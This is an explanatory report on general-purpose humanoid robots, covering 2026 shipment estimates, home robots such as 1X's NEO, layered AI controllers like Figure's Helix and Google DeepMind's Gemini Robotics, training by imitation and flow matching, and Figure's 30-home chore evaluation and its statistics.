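# General-purpose AI in humanoid robots: household and trade work, safety, liability and supervision

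## What general-purpose humanoids are and where they work now

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Universities and companies have built them for decades, mostly for research and display. Their software changed in the 2020s, and neural networks that learn from examples now control their movements. A single network can attempt many different jobs, including chores in homes its developers have never visited. Makers call these robots general-purpose humanoids, but they still fail often, so the name describes the goal better than the performance so far.

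Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady's *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026). They shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count by the market research firm Counterpoint cited in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Very few of those machines do housework.

### Programmed robots and trained robots

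A conventional industrial robot is usually an arm on a fixed base. A technician programs one motion, such as a weld or a pass with a paint gun, and the arm repeats it thousands of times a day. It often doesn't need vision, because a fixture holds every part in the same place. An arm without vision will miss a part that sits a few centimetres to the left, and it may keep moving when a person is in the way, which is why factories put fences around these robots. Rachman and colleagues report that around 5 million such single-purpose machines are in use. Humanoids are far less common. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts Chinese production in 2025 at 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots.

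A general-purpose humanoid gets its abilities from a trained model. To teach it to pick up a cup, developers train a network on many examples of hands picking up cups, rather than programming the motion by hand. The network can then produce a motion for a cup that wasn't in the examples, though the motion may fail. The robot's abilities also change whenever the maker sends out new software. 1X, a Norwegian-American company that sells a home robot called NEO, promises that NEO will gain abilities with every update, according to The Robot Report. In January 2026, 1X announced an update that it claimed let NEO attempt tasks with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places (1X, 2026).

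Suppose an owner tells a humanoid to clear the dinner table. The *controller* is all the software that turns this instruction into joint movement. Within it, a *policy* is a learned function that maps what the robot senses to its next action, such as moving its hand toward a plate the camera shows. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Clearing a table takes many steps, so some developers add an *embodied reasoning model*, which interprets the scene, plans the steps and calls a VLA or other tools to carry them out. A *degree of freedom* is one independent way in which a joint or body can move; an elbow hinge has one. If the developers took no training data from this house, the attempt is *zero-shot*. Studies use that term loosely to mean that the room, the plates or both are new, so each result needs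 its own definition.

When a robot gets stuck, a person elsewhere may take control of its movements, which is called *teleoperation*. An *intervention* is any moment when a person, in the room or elsewhere, takes over, corrects or stops the robot. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. A *fleet* is all the robots that run the same maker's software and that someone can update or halt together.

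The remaining terms concern harm. A *protective stop* is an automatic halt meant to prevent injury, after which work can resume. A *safety-rated function* is a protective function that engineers have assessed against a machine-safety standard for its probability of failure. Software that tends to avoid people does not qualify without that assessment. *Semantic safety* means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and what they mean in context. For example, a robot that can safely move a bottle of bleach should still not put it down next to a salad.

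### Why build a robot like a person?

Buildings and tools are designed for human bodies. Stairs suit the length of human legs, door handles are within easy reach of an adult's hand, and a spray bottle needs fingers that squeeze while the palm holds on. A machine with similar proportions could in principle use all of these without changes to the house. The Polish journalist Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, attributes the human-like limbs of household robots to the home environment. A human-like shape may also help with training, because the internet has a vast amount of video of people using their hands. 1X trains NEO partly on such video, and a robot with arms and fingers can presumably learn more from it than one with a suction cup.

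A wheeled base, however, needs fewer motors than two legs, costs less and stays upright when the power fails. Rachman and colleagues observe that a strong wind can unsettle a state-of-the-art humanoid and that mechanical hands remain far less dexterous than human ones. They expect much near-term "physical AI" to take less human forms. Some humanoid makers are also using wheels. In January 2026, the Chinese firm Galbot launched a model with two arms on a wheeled base, for heavy loads in factories and warehouses.

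The two sides are partly arguing about different limbs, since handles, drawers and tools are a reason to give a robot hands at human height, but only stairs, thresholds and littered floors are a reason to give it legs. In a flat on one level, a wheeled robot with good hands could reach nearly everything a walking one could. The full human body therefore makes most sense in houses with several storeys and on building sites. It makes least sense on the flat floors of factories and shops, where humanoids have paying work today.

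### Shipments in 2026

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. It counted more than 16,000 from July to September, about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half. The table gives its figures by maker. Those in the last column are approximate because they are each maker's third-quarter share multiplied by 16,000.

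| Maker | First half, units | First half, share | Third quarter, share | Third quarter, implied units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 | 43% | 28.8% | 4,600 |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 31% | 26.1% | 4,200 |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | 4.4% | 19.8% | 3,200 |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | 5% | 5.0% | 800 |
| Booster Robotics | outside top five | – | 5.3% | 850 |
| Leju Robotics | 650 | 2.9% | outside top five | – |

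AgiBot lost share even though the 4,600 robots it shipped were close to its quarterly average for the first half. UBTech shipped roughly three times as many humanoids in three months as in the previous six. All six makers are Chinese. The research firm Omdia estimated that the American companies Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, as reported in Fortune (2026).

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three estimates for the first half of 2026: 22,000 from Counterpoint, 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese vendors. The research firm IDC estimated nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. cites two company filings that offer a partial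 check. UBTech's half-year report lists 921 full-size humanoids, close to Counterpoint's figure for the company. Unitree's prospectus gives 5,215 humanoids for 2025, but Omdia had estimated 4,200 in January, as TechNode (2026) reported. An error of a fifth for a single maker seems to be normal. Errors of that size are much too small to explain the growth from year to year.

Forecasts for the whole of 2026 differ more. Counterpoint projects over 50,000 robots, which looks easy to reach because it requires only 12,000 more in the last quarter. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 from the Japanese firm Yano Research. On Counterpoint's count, that would require about 44,000 robots in the last quarter, nearly three times the third-quarter figure. Unless Yano includes machines that Counterpoint leaves out, 82,000 is probably too high.

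### What the shipped robots do

Entertainment and performance, together with data production and research, made up more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. In data production, companies buy humanoids, have people steer them through tasks, and record the results to train the next model. Many of today's robots are used mainly for this purpose. Service and guidance took roughly 19% of shipments, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Household work is not among these categories, which together cover at least 97% of shipments.

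TechNode instead reports that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of first-half shipments. Different definitions may explain most of the gap, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance is both a commercial deployment and a performer. IDC (2026) agrees with Counterpoint, putting more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

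Parks, shops and other public venues accounted for the great majority of the growth in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint data reported by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks in southern China by the end of the year. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) includes a picture of one of them giving a tea ceremony demonstration. Galbot's robots work in pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan, and a Galbot executive has spoken of robots in about 200 stores. These venues suit robots because the robots can repeat a short routine, staff are close by, and a small mistake such as spilling tea does little harm.

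Factory work leaves less room for error, and fewer humanoids do it. AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car components. UBTech aims its Walker S at car and electronics plants and now expects to ship 5,000 of them in 2026. But UBTech's founder, who has good reason to present humanoids favorably, has described those in Chinese factories as "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS.

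### NEO and the home market

1X's NEO is the most prominent humanoid for private homes. It has a soft body under a washable cover, stands about 1.68 metres tall and weighs about 30 kilograms, which is unusually light for its height. *Humanoid Robots 2026*, by the consultancy Roland Berger, gives 65 to 80 kilograms as the weight of a typical full-size humanoid and 30 to 40 kilograms as the weight of machines no taller than 1.4 metres. According to Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment, and runs for four hours on a charge.

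1X says that NEO can carry 25 kilograms and that each hand and wrist together have 25 degrees of freedom, compared with the 27 usually attributed to the human hand. In July 2026 the company released a video of the hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. Engineers had programmed some of those movements in advance and steered others live, as the Chinese site ifeng pointed out in *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026), so the video demonstrates the hardware but provides little evidence of what NEO can do alone. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, also distinguished capable hands from the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. 1X promises that from the first day NEO will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off lights. Owners can book a remote operator from the company for chores NEO has not learned.

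As of early December 2026, 1X's NEO is best treated as a product on order, since none of the sources cited here records a delivery to a paying customer. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025 and, by its own account in *NEO Factory*, took 10,000 in five days, its entire planned production for the following year. The deposit is $200, a hundredth of the price, so the figure measures interest more than sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the company has since opened a factory in Hayward, California, with capacity for 10,000 robots in the first year and a target of more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. 1X's press release on the factory, reposted by the site ohsem.me, says the robots coming off the line go to the company's laboratory and to internal home testing. According to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household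 robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, the plan was for private customers to receive the first robots by the end of 2026. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described NEO as a pre-order on 9 October.

Other makers are further from offering robots that do housework. Unitree sells a small humanoid from $4,900, but its customers mostly want robots for research, education and entertainment. UBTech has started a home brand, UWORLD, for companionship, education and entertainment rather than chores. Tesla wants to sell its Optimus robot for less than $20,000, according to eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*.

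### Why a home is harder than a factory

Engineers can adapt a factory to the robot by choosing the lighting, marking the floor, fixing the position of every part and giving the machine one task. They train the people who work near it and keep everyone else out. Homes lack these controls. Every home has a different layout, which changes over the course of a day. Objects lie on top of each other, and some are soft, full of hot liquid or irreplaceable. Children run up to the robot from behind and pets lie down in its path, and written warnings can't be relied on to protect either.

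Small error rates also add up. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. On a production line, a technician can clear the fault and note the cause. The owner of a home robot lacks a technician's training and may well be at work when the fault occurs.

Homes are easier for robots in one respect, because speed matters less there. A robot that works half as fast as a person is poor value on an assembly line, but hardly anyone minds if the laundry takes all afternoon. NEO's slowness may therefore lose its maker, 1X, few customers. Working slowly doesn't help a robot handle the variety of homes, though, and 1X has made that variety part of its business plan. According to investment analysts at Contrary Research, the company believes that homes are the best place to train a general-purpose robot,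 and it intends to use what NEO encounters there to improve the model. Its first customers would therefore also supply its training data.

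## How one AI controller runs a whole humanoid body

A humanoid's controller has to interpret a sentence, which may take a second, while correcting the robot's balance hundreds of times a second. Large networks interpret language well but are too slow to keep the robot balanced. Developers therefore tend to split the controller into layers, with a large network to interpret language and smaller, faster ones to control movement. They disagree about how the layers should communicate and how much a network has to learn from robots rather than from text and video.

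### From a spoken instruction to a moving joint

In July 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, demonstrated a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2 on Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. A person asked the robot to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and placed it in the bin. Google DeepMind's earlier models had controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster.

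Google DeepMind pairs this VLA with a planner, the embodied reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2. Parada credits the watering-can demonstration to the VLA and describes the planner separately, so the VLA may well have handled such a short instruction without it. Jobs that last several minutes need both. If the two models shared the watering-can errand, it would go roughly like this:

1. The planner receives the person's speech and a continuous video feed. It breaks the request into steps, such as walking to the table, picking up the can, carrying it to the shelves and lowering it into the green bin.
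2. The planner calls the VLA as a tool, which means that it sends a request to another piece of software. The request is an ordinary sentence, such as "pick up the watering can".
3. The VLA combines the sentence with the latest camera images and outputs motor commands for the legs, arms and fingers.
4. The planner keeps processing the video and estimates how far the step has progressed. If the can slips, it can call the VLA again for that step without restarting the whole job.
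5. Once the planner classifies the step as complete, it sends the next sentence, until no steps remain.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can register other tools in the same way, including navigation software and Google Search. The planner can also work out the next step while the robot is moving, which removes the long pauses between actions typical of earlier systems.

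A VLA can divide a step further before it moves. The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier generation, gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The planner checks the weather forecast and tells the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA turns that into an action lasting a few seconds, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and may then write out a smaller motion, such as moving the gripper to the left, before it outputs any motor command. The team found that writing out these intermediate steps improved progress on multi-step tasks. Its explanation is that turning a broad instruction into a narrow one is mostly a language problem, which the underlying network already handles well, and that a narrow instruction is easier to convert into movement.

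On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced a newer VLA in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The company's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises that the model controls the robot's centre of gravity as it steps, squats and bends. The arrangement still consists of three models: the new VLA, the planner and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself.

### Three layers at three speeds

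Parada's announcement of Gemini Robotics 2 gives no model sizes or update rates. Figure, an American humanoid maker, has published many of these numbers for its own controller. Figure's *Helix* describes a first version that moved only the upper body, and *Introducing Helix 02*, published a year later, describes one that also controls the legs.

Helix 02 has three layers. System 2 is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text. System 1, the visuomotor policy, turns sensor readings into target joint positions. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands that keep the robot upright. The table takes System 2's inputs, rate and size, and System 1's size, from the first Helix. A parameter is an adjustable number that a network learns.

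| Layer | Updates per second | Parameters | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 to 9 | 7 billion | Camera images, wrist and finger positions, the instruction | A latent vector that encodes the goal |
| System 1 | 200 | 80 million | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, the body's joint positions, the latent vector | Targets for every joint |
| System 0 | 1,000 | 10 million | Joint state, motion of the robot's base, System 1's targets | Commands to the actuators |

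The latent vector is a list of numbers that carries the information about the goal that System 1 needs. Engineers can't read it the way they can read a sentence.

System 1 issues a new target every 5 milliseconds, which amounts to between 22 and 29 targets for each update from System 2. It doesn't wait for these updates but combines the newest sensor readings with whatever latent vector is in memory, so its goal is always a little older than the sensor readings. Figure built the same delay into the training. If the two networks had been trained on perfectly matched inputs, the robot would have first encountered the delay in use.

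The first Helix controlled 35 degrees of freedom, including the fingers, wrists, torso and head, at 200 updates a second. Along with the motor commands, its System 1 output an estimate of the percentage of the task completed, which let the software start the next skill at the right time. Gemini Robotics ER 2 estimates progress for the same purpose, but it does so from video and is separate from the model that controls the robot's movements.

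Legs make the problem harder because a heavy object in the hands shifts the robot's balance and each step changes what the hands can reach. Older controllers avoided this by making the robot stop and stabilise before it reached for anything, then walk again. With Helix 02, Figure's robot can carry dishes while it walks. In one video it unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes and 61 actions, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The video shows one successful run, and Figure's post gives no success rate.

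Helix 02 consists of several neural networks, though Figure calls it a single neural system. Figure trained one of them, System 0, entirely in simulation. The phrase "single neural system" makes sense if it means that learned networks control everything from camera image to joint movement, with no hand-written rules for switching between walking and grasping. System 0 alone replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

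### How developers train a VLA

Training usually begins with people teleoperating a robot through tasks while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The controller then learns to imitate these recordings. Figure collected about 500 hours of them for the first Helix. A vision-language model then wrote the instruction that would have led to each clip, so Figure could pair instructions with movements without much labelling by hand.

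The network learns to predict what the demonstrator did next. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, a paper from the American company Physical Intelligence about its VLA of that name, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over its examples. The policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns probabilities to possible actions. The subscript $t$ is the present moment, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the series of actions from now until $H$ time steps ahead, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the cameras and joint sensors recorded over the last $T$ steps, and $C_t$ is the prompt, such as "clean up the kitchen". Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the demonstrator's real actions as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the imitation loss, which is the same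 expression with a minus sign in front.

The series $a_{t:t+H}$ is an *action chunk*, a short stretch of movement that the policy predicts all at once. The robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the policy predicts again. Suppose a robot takes 50 actions a second and each chunk holds 50 of them. A network that needs a fifth of a second per prediction is far too slow to choose every action separately, but it can easily supply a new chunk every half second. The robot then spends that half second acting on an old image. Longer chunks make movement smoother but reactions slower.

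The simplest way to train on such data is regression, which Figure used for Helix. The network outputs one action, and the loss measures how far it is from the demonstrator's action, commonly as the squared difference. Regression with the squared difference is a special case of the formula above, where the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around a single best action.

Regression can fail when demonstrators solve a task in different ways. If a mug stands between the robot's hand and the watering can, for example, half the demonstrators might reach 10 centimetres to the left of the mug and half 10 centimetres to the right. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two paths, which goes through the mug.

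Flow matching avoids this averaging, and π0.7 uses it. During training, the software takes a real action chunk $a$ and a chunk of pure random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1. It then mixes them:

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the real action. The network learns which direction leads from the noise to the action. In its standard form, the loss is

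$$L_{FM}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(a^{\tau}, \tau, o, C) - (a - \epsilon)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

In this formula, $v_\theta$ is the direction the network predicts, $o$ is the recent observations and $C$ is the prompt. The term $a - \epsilon$ is the true direction, the double bars denote the length of the difference, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over examples, noise samples and values of $\tau$. To produce a movement, the robot's computer draws fresh noise and moves it a short way in the predicted direction, perhaps ten times, until the noise has become an action chunk. In the mug example, some random starting points end up on the left-hand route, others on the right-hand route, and very few in the middle.

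π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. A vision-language model accounts for 4 billion, and most of the rest belong to an "action expert", a smaller network that does the flow matching. Physical Intelligence blocks the corrections that the action expert generates during training from reaching the larger model, which learns from a steadier objective of its own. Figure did the opposite with Helix and let corrections from System 1 pass back into System 2, so that the two would learn a common code. Physical Intelligence's approach better protects what the large model learned from the internet, while Figure's ties the goal more closely to the movement. The two companies use different robots and data, so their results don't settle which is better.

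### Learning from people and from simulation

Teleoperation is expensive because every hour of data takes an hour of a person's work and an hour of robot time. Video of people is much cheaper. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes collecting first-person video of people going about their lives in homes belonging to Brookfield, a property investor with more than 100,000 residential units. After training on such video alone, Helix could respond to "go to the fridge" by steering the robot through cluttered rooms. Figure calls this zero-shot transfer, meaning that no robot had demonstrated navigation. The company doesn't say whether the test rooms appeared in the video.

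Walking to a fridge is probably the easiest thing to learn this way. The network outputs only how fast to move forwards or sideways and how fast to turn, all of which can be worked out from how the camera's view shifts. A video of someone picking up an egg shows where their fingers went but not how hard they pressed, which is one reason developers still pay for teleoperation.

Balance needs a different kind of training because nobody can steer a robot's ankles by remote control a thousand times a second. Figure began with more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, converted to fit its robot's joints. It then trained System 0 to follow that motion while staying upright, using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that bring higher rewards. Without human motion to follow, a designer would have to write separate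 rewards for walking, crouching and turning, and then make them work together.

Figure trained the network in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, where a fall damages no hardware. No simulator matches the real world exactly, so Figure varied the simulated conditions widely. Training on many different floors and body weights makes it more likely that the network will also work on the real robot.

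### Prompts that describe how to do a task

A large collection of robot data contains neat work, slow work and failures. A model trained only to imitate the data copies all of it, so its behavior tends toward the average. Developers used to discard the bad episodes. Ai and colleagues keep and label them so that π0.7 can learn from failures without repeating them.

Each training example for π0.7 comes with the task and, in most cases, several further descriptions:

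- the current subtask, such as opening the fridge door while cleaning the kitchen
- the length of the episode in steps, in bins of 500, so that an episode of 1,900 steps gets the label "2000 steps"
- a score from 1 to 5 for quality
- a label for whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch of movement
- subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a moment later from each camera

The network therefore learns to match both slow, clumsy attempts and fast, clean ones to their labels. At run time the prompt specifies a short, high-quality episode. Training also leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so the robot can still work when some are missing. The method relies on careful labelling, because if labellers give sloppy episodes a 5, a prompt that specifies a 5 will produce sloppy work.

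Subgoal images are useful where words are too vague. A picture of the gripper around a fridge handle can show how to hold it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out. A separate network generates these images from the current camera view and the subtask. Physical Intelligence built it from a 14-billion-parameter model, almost three times the size of π0.7, so generating the images takes a lot of computing.

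People can also coach the robot aloud. Researchers talked π0.7 step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They can then use the recorded coaching to train a planner that gives the same instructions without a person. Teaching a sequence this way takes much less work than teleoperation if the robot can already perform the individual movements. All of these tasks use arms and hands, so they provide little evidence of how well π0.7 could control legs.

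### Three ways to divide the work

Helix 02's controller uses learned networks for every step from camera pixels to joint control. Gemini Robotics 2 uses a planner that gives plain-language instructions to a vision-language-action model (VLA). In a third design, a general-purpose model works without a VLA and calls *movement primitives*, which are ready-made routines for actions such as grasping.

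Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Google model, is the main recent case of control through primitives. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes three control demonstrations from October. In one, a real arm on a table set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside it. The developers drew a grid with lines 2 centimetres apart over the wrist camera's picture. Argon used the grid to choose coordinates, sent a command specifying the grasp point and angle, and then received a new picture. Rao's prompt allows two to four calls for coarse work and eight to twenty for fine positioning. Rao labels the demonstration zero-shot, apparently because Argon had no training on that arm, but the prompt listed all the primitives and gave detailed advice on using them.

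Another demonstration used a real Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fitted with an arm. Argon built a simulated copy of a pedal bin and practised balancing on three legs in the simulation. The real Spot then stepped on the pedal and dropped soda cans into the bin. In the remaining demonstration, hands arranged Scrabble tiles to spell "Argon" inside a model that generates video, without a physical robot. The two real machines were an arm and a quadruped, not humanoids.

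Google launched a faster and cheaper model on 12 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026). It too can control a real six-axis arm from a camera view and a goal in plain language, according to Hunt's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Neon With Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 58 Score* (2026). It scored 58, about the same as Argon, on eight tabletop tasks that included pouring a drink. Hunt describes no humanoid demonstration either.

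The closest test on a humanoid body is a simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints. The models had five practice episodes per task and could keep the notes and code they wrote. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, they got only five dishes into the rack.

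That result is what one would expect from these designs. A model can express in code the few decisions needed to walk to a goal, but handling a slippery plate takes many small corrections in response to touch and sight. A model that sends one command and then waits for a new picture makes these corrections too slowly, whereas a trained policy such as Helix's System 1 makes 200 a second. A general model controlling a real robot is also limited to the primitives it has been given, so if nobody has written a routine for tying a knot, it has to assemble one from smaller movements.

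A general model needs no demonstrations, and it improves whenever its maker releases a stronger version. Engineers can also read its commands. A planner paired with a VLA keeps some of this readability because the two communicate in sentences. If Apollo 2 puts the can on the wrong shelf, an engineer can tell from the log whether the planner named the wrong shelf or the VLA missed the right one. Helix uses a latent vector instead of sentences, which makes the fault much harder to find. Figure trades readability for a goal signal that can carry details no sentence would include.

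The designs are also converging. A planner can use a VLA as a tool, much as it would use a very capable primitive. Hunt reports that Google has moved the specialised skills of Gemini Robotics ER 2 into Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so a general-purpose model can now do much of the planner's job. The most likely combination for humanoids seems to be a general model that plans, a VLA that handles objects and a small, fast network that keeps the body upright. Of these, only the planning model can work without data about robots or bodies.

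### Moving a skill to a new body

The same command to bend the elbow by 20 degrees puts the hand in different places on robots with different forearm lengths. A robot with an extra wrist joint needs a command that a network trained on a robot without that joint has never produced. So for years, developers trained a separate network for each robot.

Gemini Robotics 1.5 uses the same parameters to control the Apollo humanoid and two pairs of robot arms, ALOHA and the Bi-arm Franka. Its developers trained it on data from all three robots, using a method called Motion Transfer that is meant to align similar movements on different bodies. They then tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's data. ALOHA and the Franka could each do tasks from the other's data, and Apollo could do some tasks from ALOHA's.

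The humanoid gained most from the other robots' data because it had little of its own, but the Motion Transfer method helped it less than it helped the others. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* suggests that the method may lose its effect when the bodies differ too much. Most existing robot data come from arms on tables, so they are useful to a humanoid but probably can't replace data from humanoids.

Google DeepMind now says its smaller VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot that had no laundry in its training data, about as well as expert teleoperators did on their first attempts with that robot. Both results concern arms, so they don't show that a controller could learn to walk in an unfamiliar body as quickly. A walking controller like System 0 would probably need a new round of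 simulation, because Figure fitted the human motion data to the joints of its own robot.

### On the robot or in the cloud

System 1 updates every 5 milliseconds, so it has to run on the robot. If a message took 50 milliseconds to reach a data centre and return, System 1 would miss ten updates and System 0 would miss fifty. A planner that sends a new sentence every few seconds can work with the same delay.

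Figure ran all of the first Helix on board the robot, on two low-power graphics chips, one for each system. Google DeepMind offers developers Gemini Robotics ER 2 through its online programming interface, with a streaming connection to keep delays short. Its smaller vision-language-action (VLA) model is for robots without a reliable network. This model takes in images, text and actions and outputs actions. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists it as available to trusted testers.

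Running the planner in the cloud allows a much larger model than the robot's battery could power, and the maker can improve it without touching the robot. But the robot depends on the owner's internet connection for planning and has to send video from inside the home to the cloud. If the connection drops while Apollo 2 is carrying the can, a VLA on board could finish the current step but would have no next instruction. The maker therefore has to decide in advance whether the robot stands still, puts the can down or continues with a simpler planner.

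### Where each layer breaks

The planner typically errs by misjudging whether a step is finished. Hansen and Xu tested this by dividing a task's progress into five equal levels and asking for the right level in each frame of video. Gemini Robotics ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Some of its wrong answers were presumably only one level off, which might do no harm in the middle of a task but matters more at the end of a step. If the planner counts the can as grasped when the fingers have only touched it, the robot will walk to the shelves without it.

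ER 2 does better at finding when a particular event happens, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is precise enough for closing a drawer. But a robot that pours 50 millilitres a second and stops one second late will put an extra 50 millilitres in the cup, so pouring and similar tasks need a faster layer to stop the robot.

A VLA breaks down when its own small errors lead to a situation its demonstrations didn't cover. If the hand closes 2 centimetres too far along the can's handle, the can hangs at an odd angle. The next camera image then looks unlike anything in the training data, the next action is a little worse, and the errors grow. Training on mistakes and recoveries reduces this problem, which is another reason to keep failed episodes, as Physical Intelligence does. Better sensors also help. The hand often blocks the head camera's view of what it is holding,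 so the newest version of Figure's robot has palm cameras and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams.

System 0 receives joint positions and the motion of the robot's base, but no images. It can react to a slip once the foot has started to move, but it can't anticipate a wet tile or a toy on the floor, so System 1 has to choose targets that avoid them. System 0 also learned only from simulation, and simulators often simplify objects like a half-full watering can, because the water shifts with every step. If the simulated loads never shifted like that, the robot will first carry one that does in somebody's home.

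## How well the robots do household and trade tasks

Few humanoid makers publish how often their robots fail at chores, and a video of one success doesn't show how often they succeed. Figure published a count in September 2026 for its newest controller, Helix 2.5. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 humanoid try to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video with the announcement.

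### Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure calls the test zero-shot because the homes and objects were new to the robot. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure had collected no data in any of the 30 homes, and its training data for the chores didn't include the toys, towels or bedding in the test. An AI model looked for overlaps between the training and test objects, and people reviewed its findings. But Figure had trained the robot on all three chores with data from other places. The test therefore measured whether the robot could do chores it had already learned, such as making a bed, in new homes with new objects. It provides no evidence about chores the robot hasn't been taught.

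Figure also used a separate version of the network for each chore, according to Park (2026) in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. All three versions came from the same pretrained model, and Figure kept each one fixed across all 30 homes. An owner who wanted all three chores done would need either software that switches between versions or a single version that can do all three.

The robots got no partial credit. Putting 13 of 14 toys in the basket earned nothing, nor did folding a towel but leaving it on the table. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure. Before each trial, staff threw the toys around, crumpled the towels and messed up the beds, without returning anything to a fixed position. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the people scoring didn't know which version of the controller was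 running.

| Chore | Requirement for success | No pretraining | Helix 2.5 | Implied rate per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | 13 to 15 toys in a basket, one minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% per toy |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket, three minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% per towel |
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet flat, one minute for each pillow and each side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% per pillow or corner |

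The last column is a rough calculation from the counts. If a chore has $n$ items and the robot handles each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the chore with probability $p^n$. For tidying, a 40% success rate with 14 toys gives $p = 0.40^{1/14} \approx 0.94$. Tidying has the worst score of the three chores despite having the best rate per item, because the robot has to get 14 things right in one trial rather than four. Some rooms are harder than others, so the true average per item is probably a little lower than the column shows.

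If the three chores succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting them all done in one evening is 0.40 × 0.62 × 0.67, or about 17%.

### How precise is the 56%?

With 420 trials, a simple 95% interval for the success rate is

$$0.564 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{420}} = 0.564 \pm 0.047$$

or about 52% to 61%. This formula treats every trial as independent, but Figure ran an average of 14 trials in each home. A dim bedroom with little space around the bed may spoil every attempt at that bed, so 14 trials in one home contain less information than 14 trials in 14 homes.

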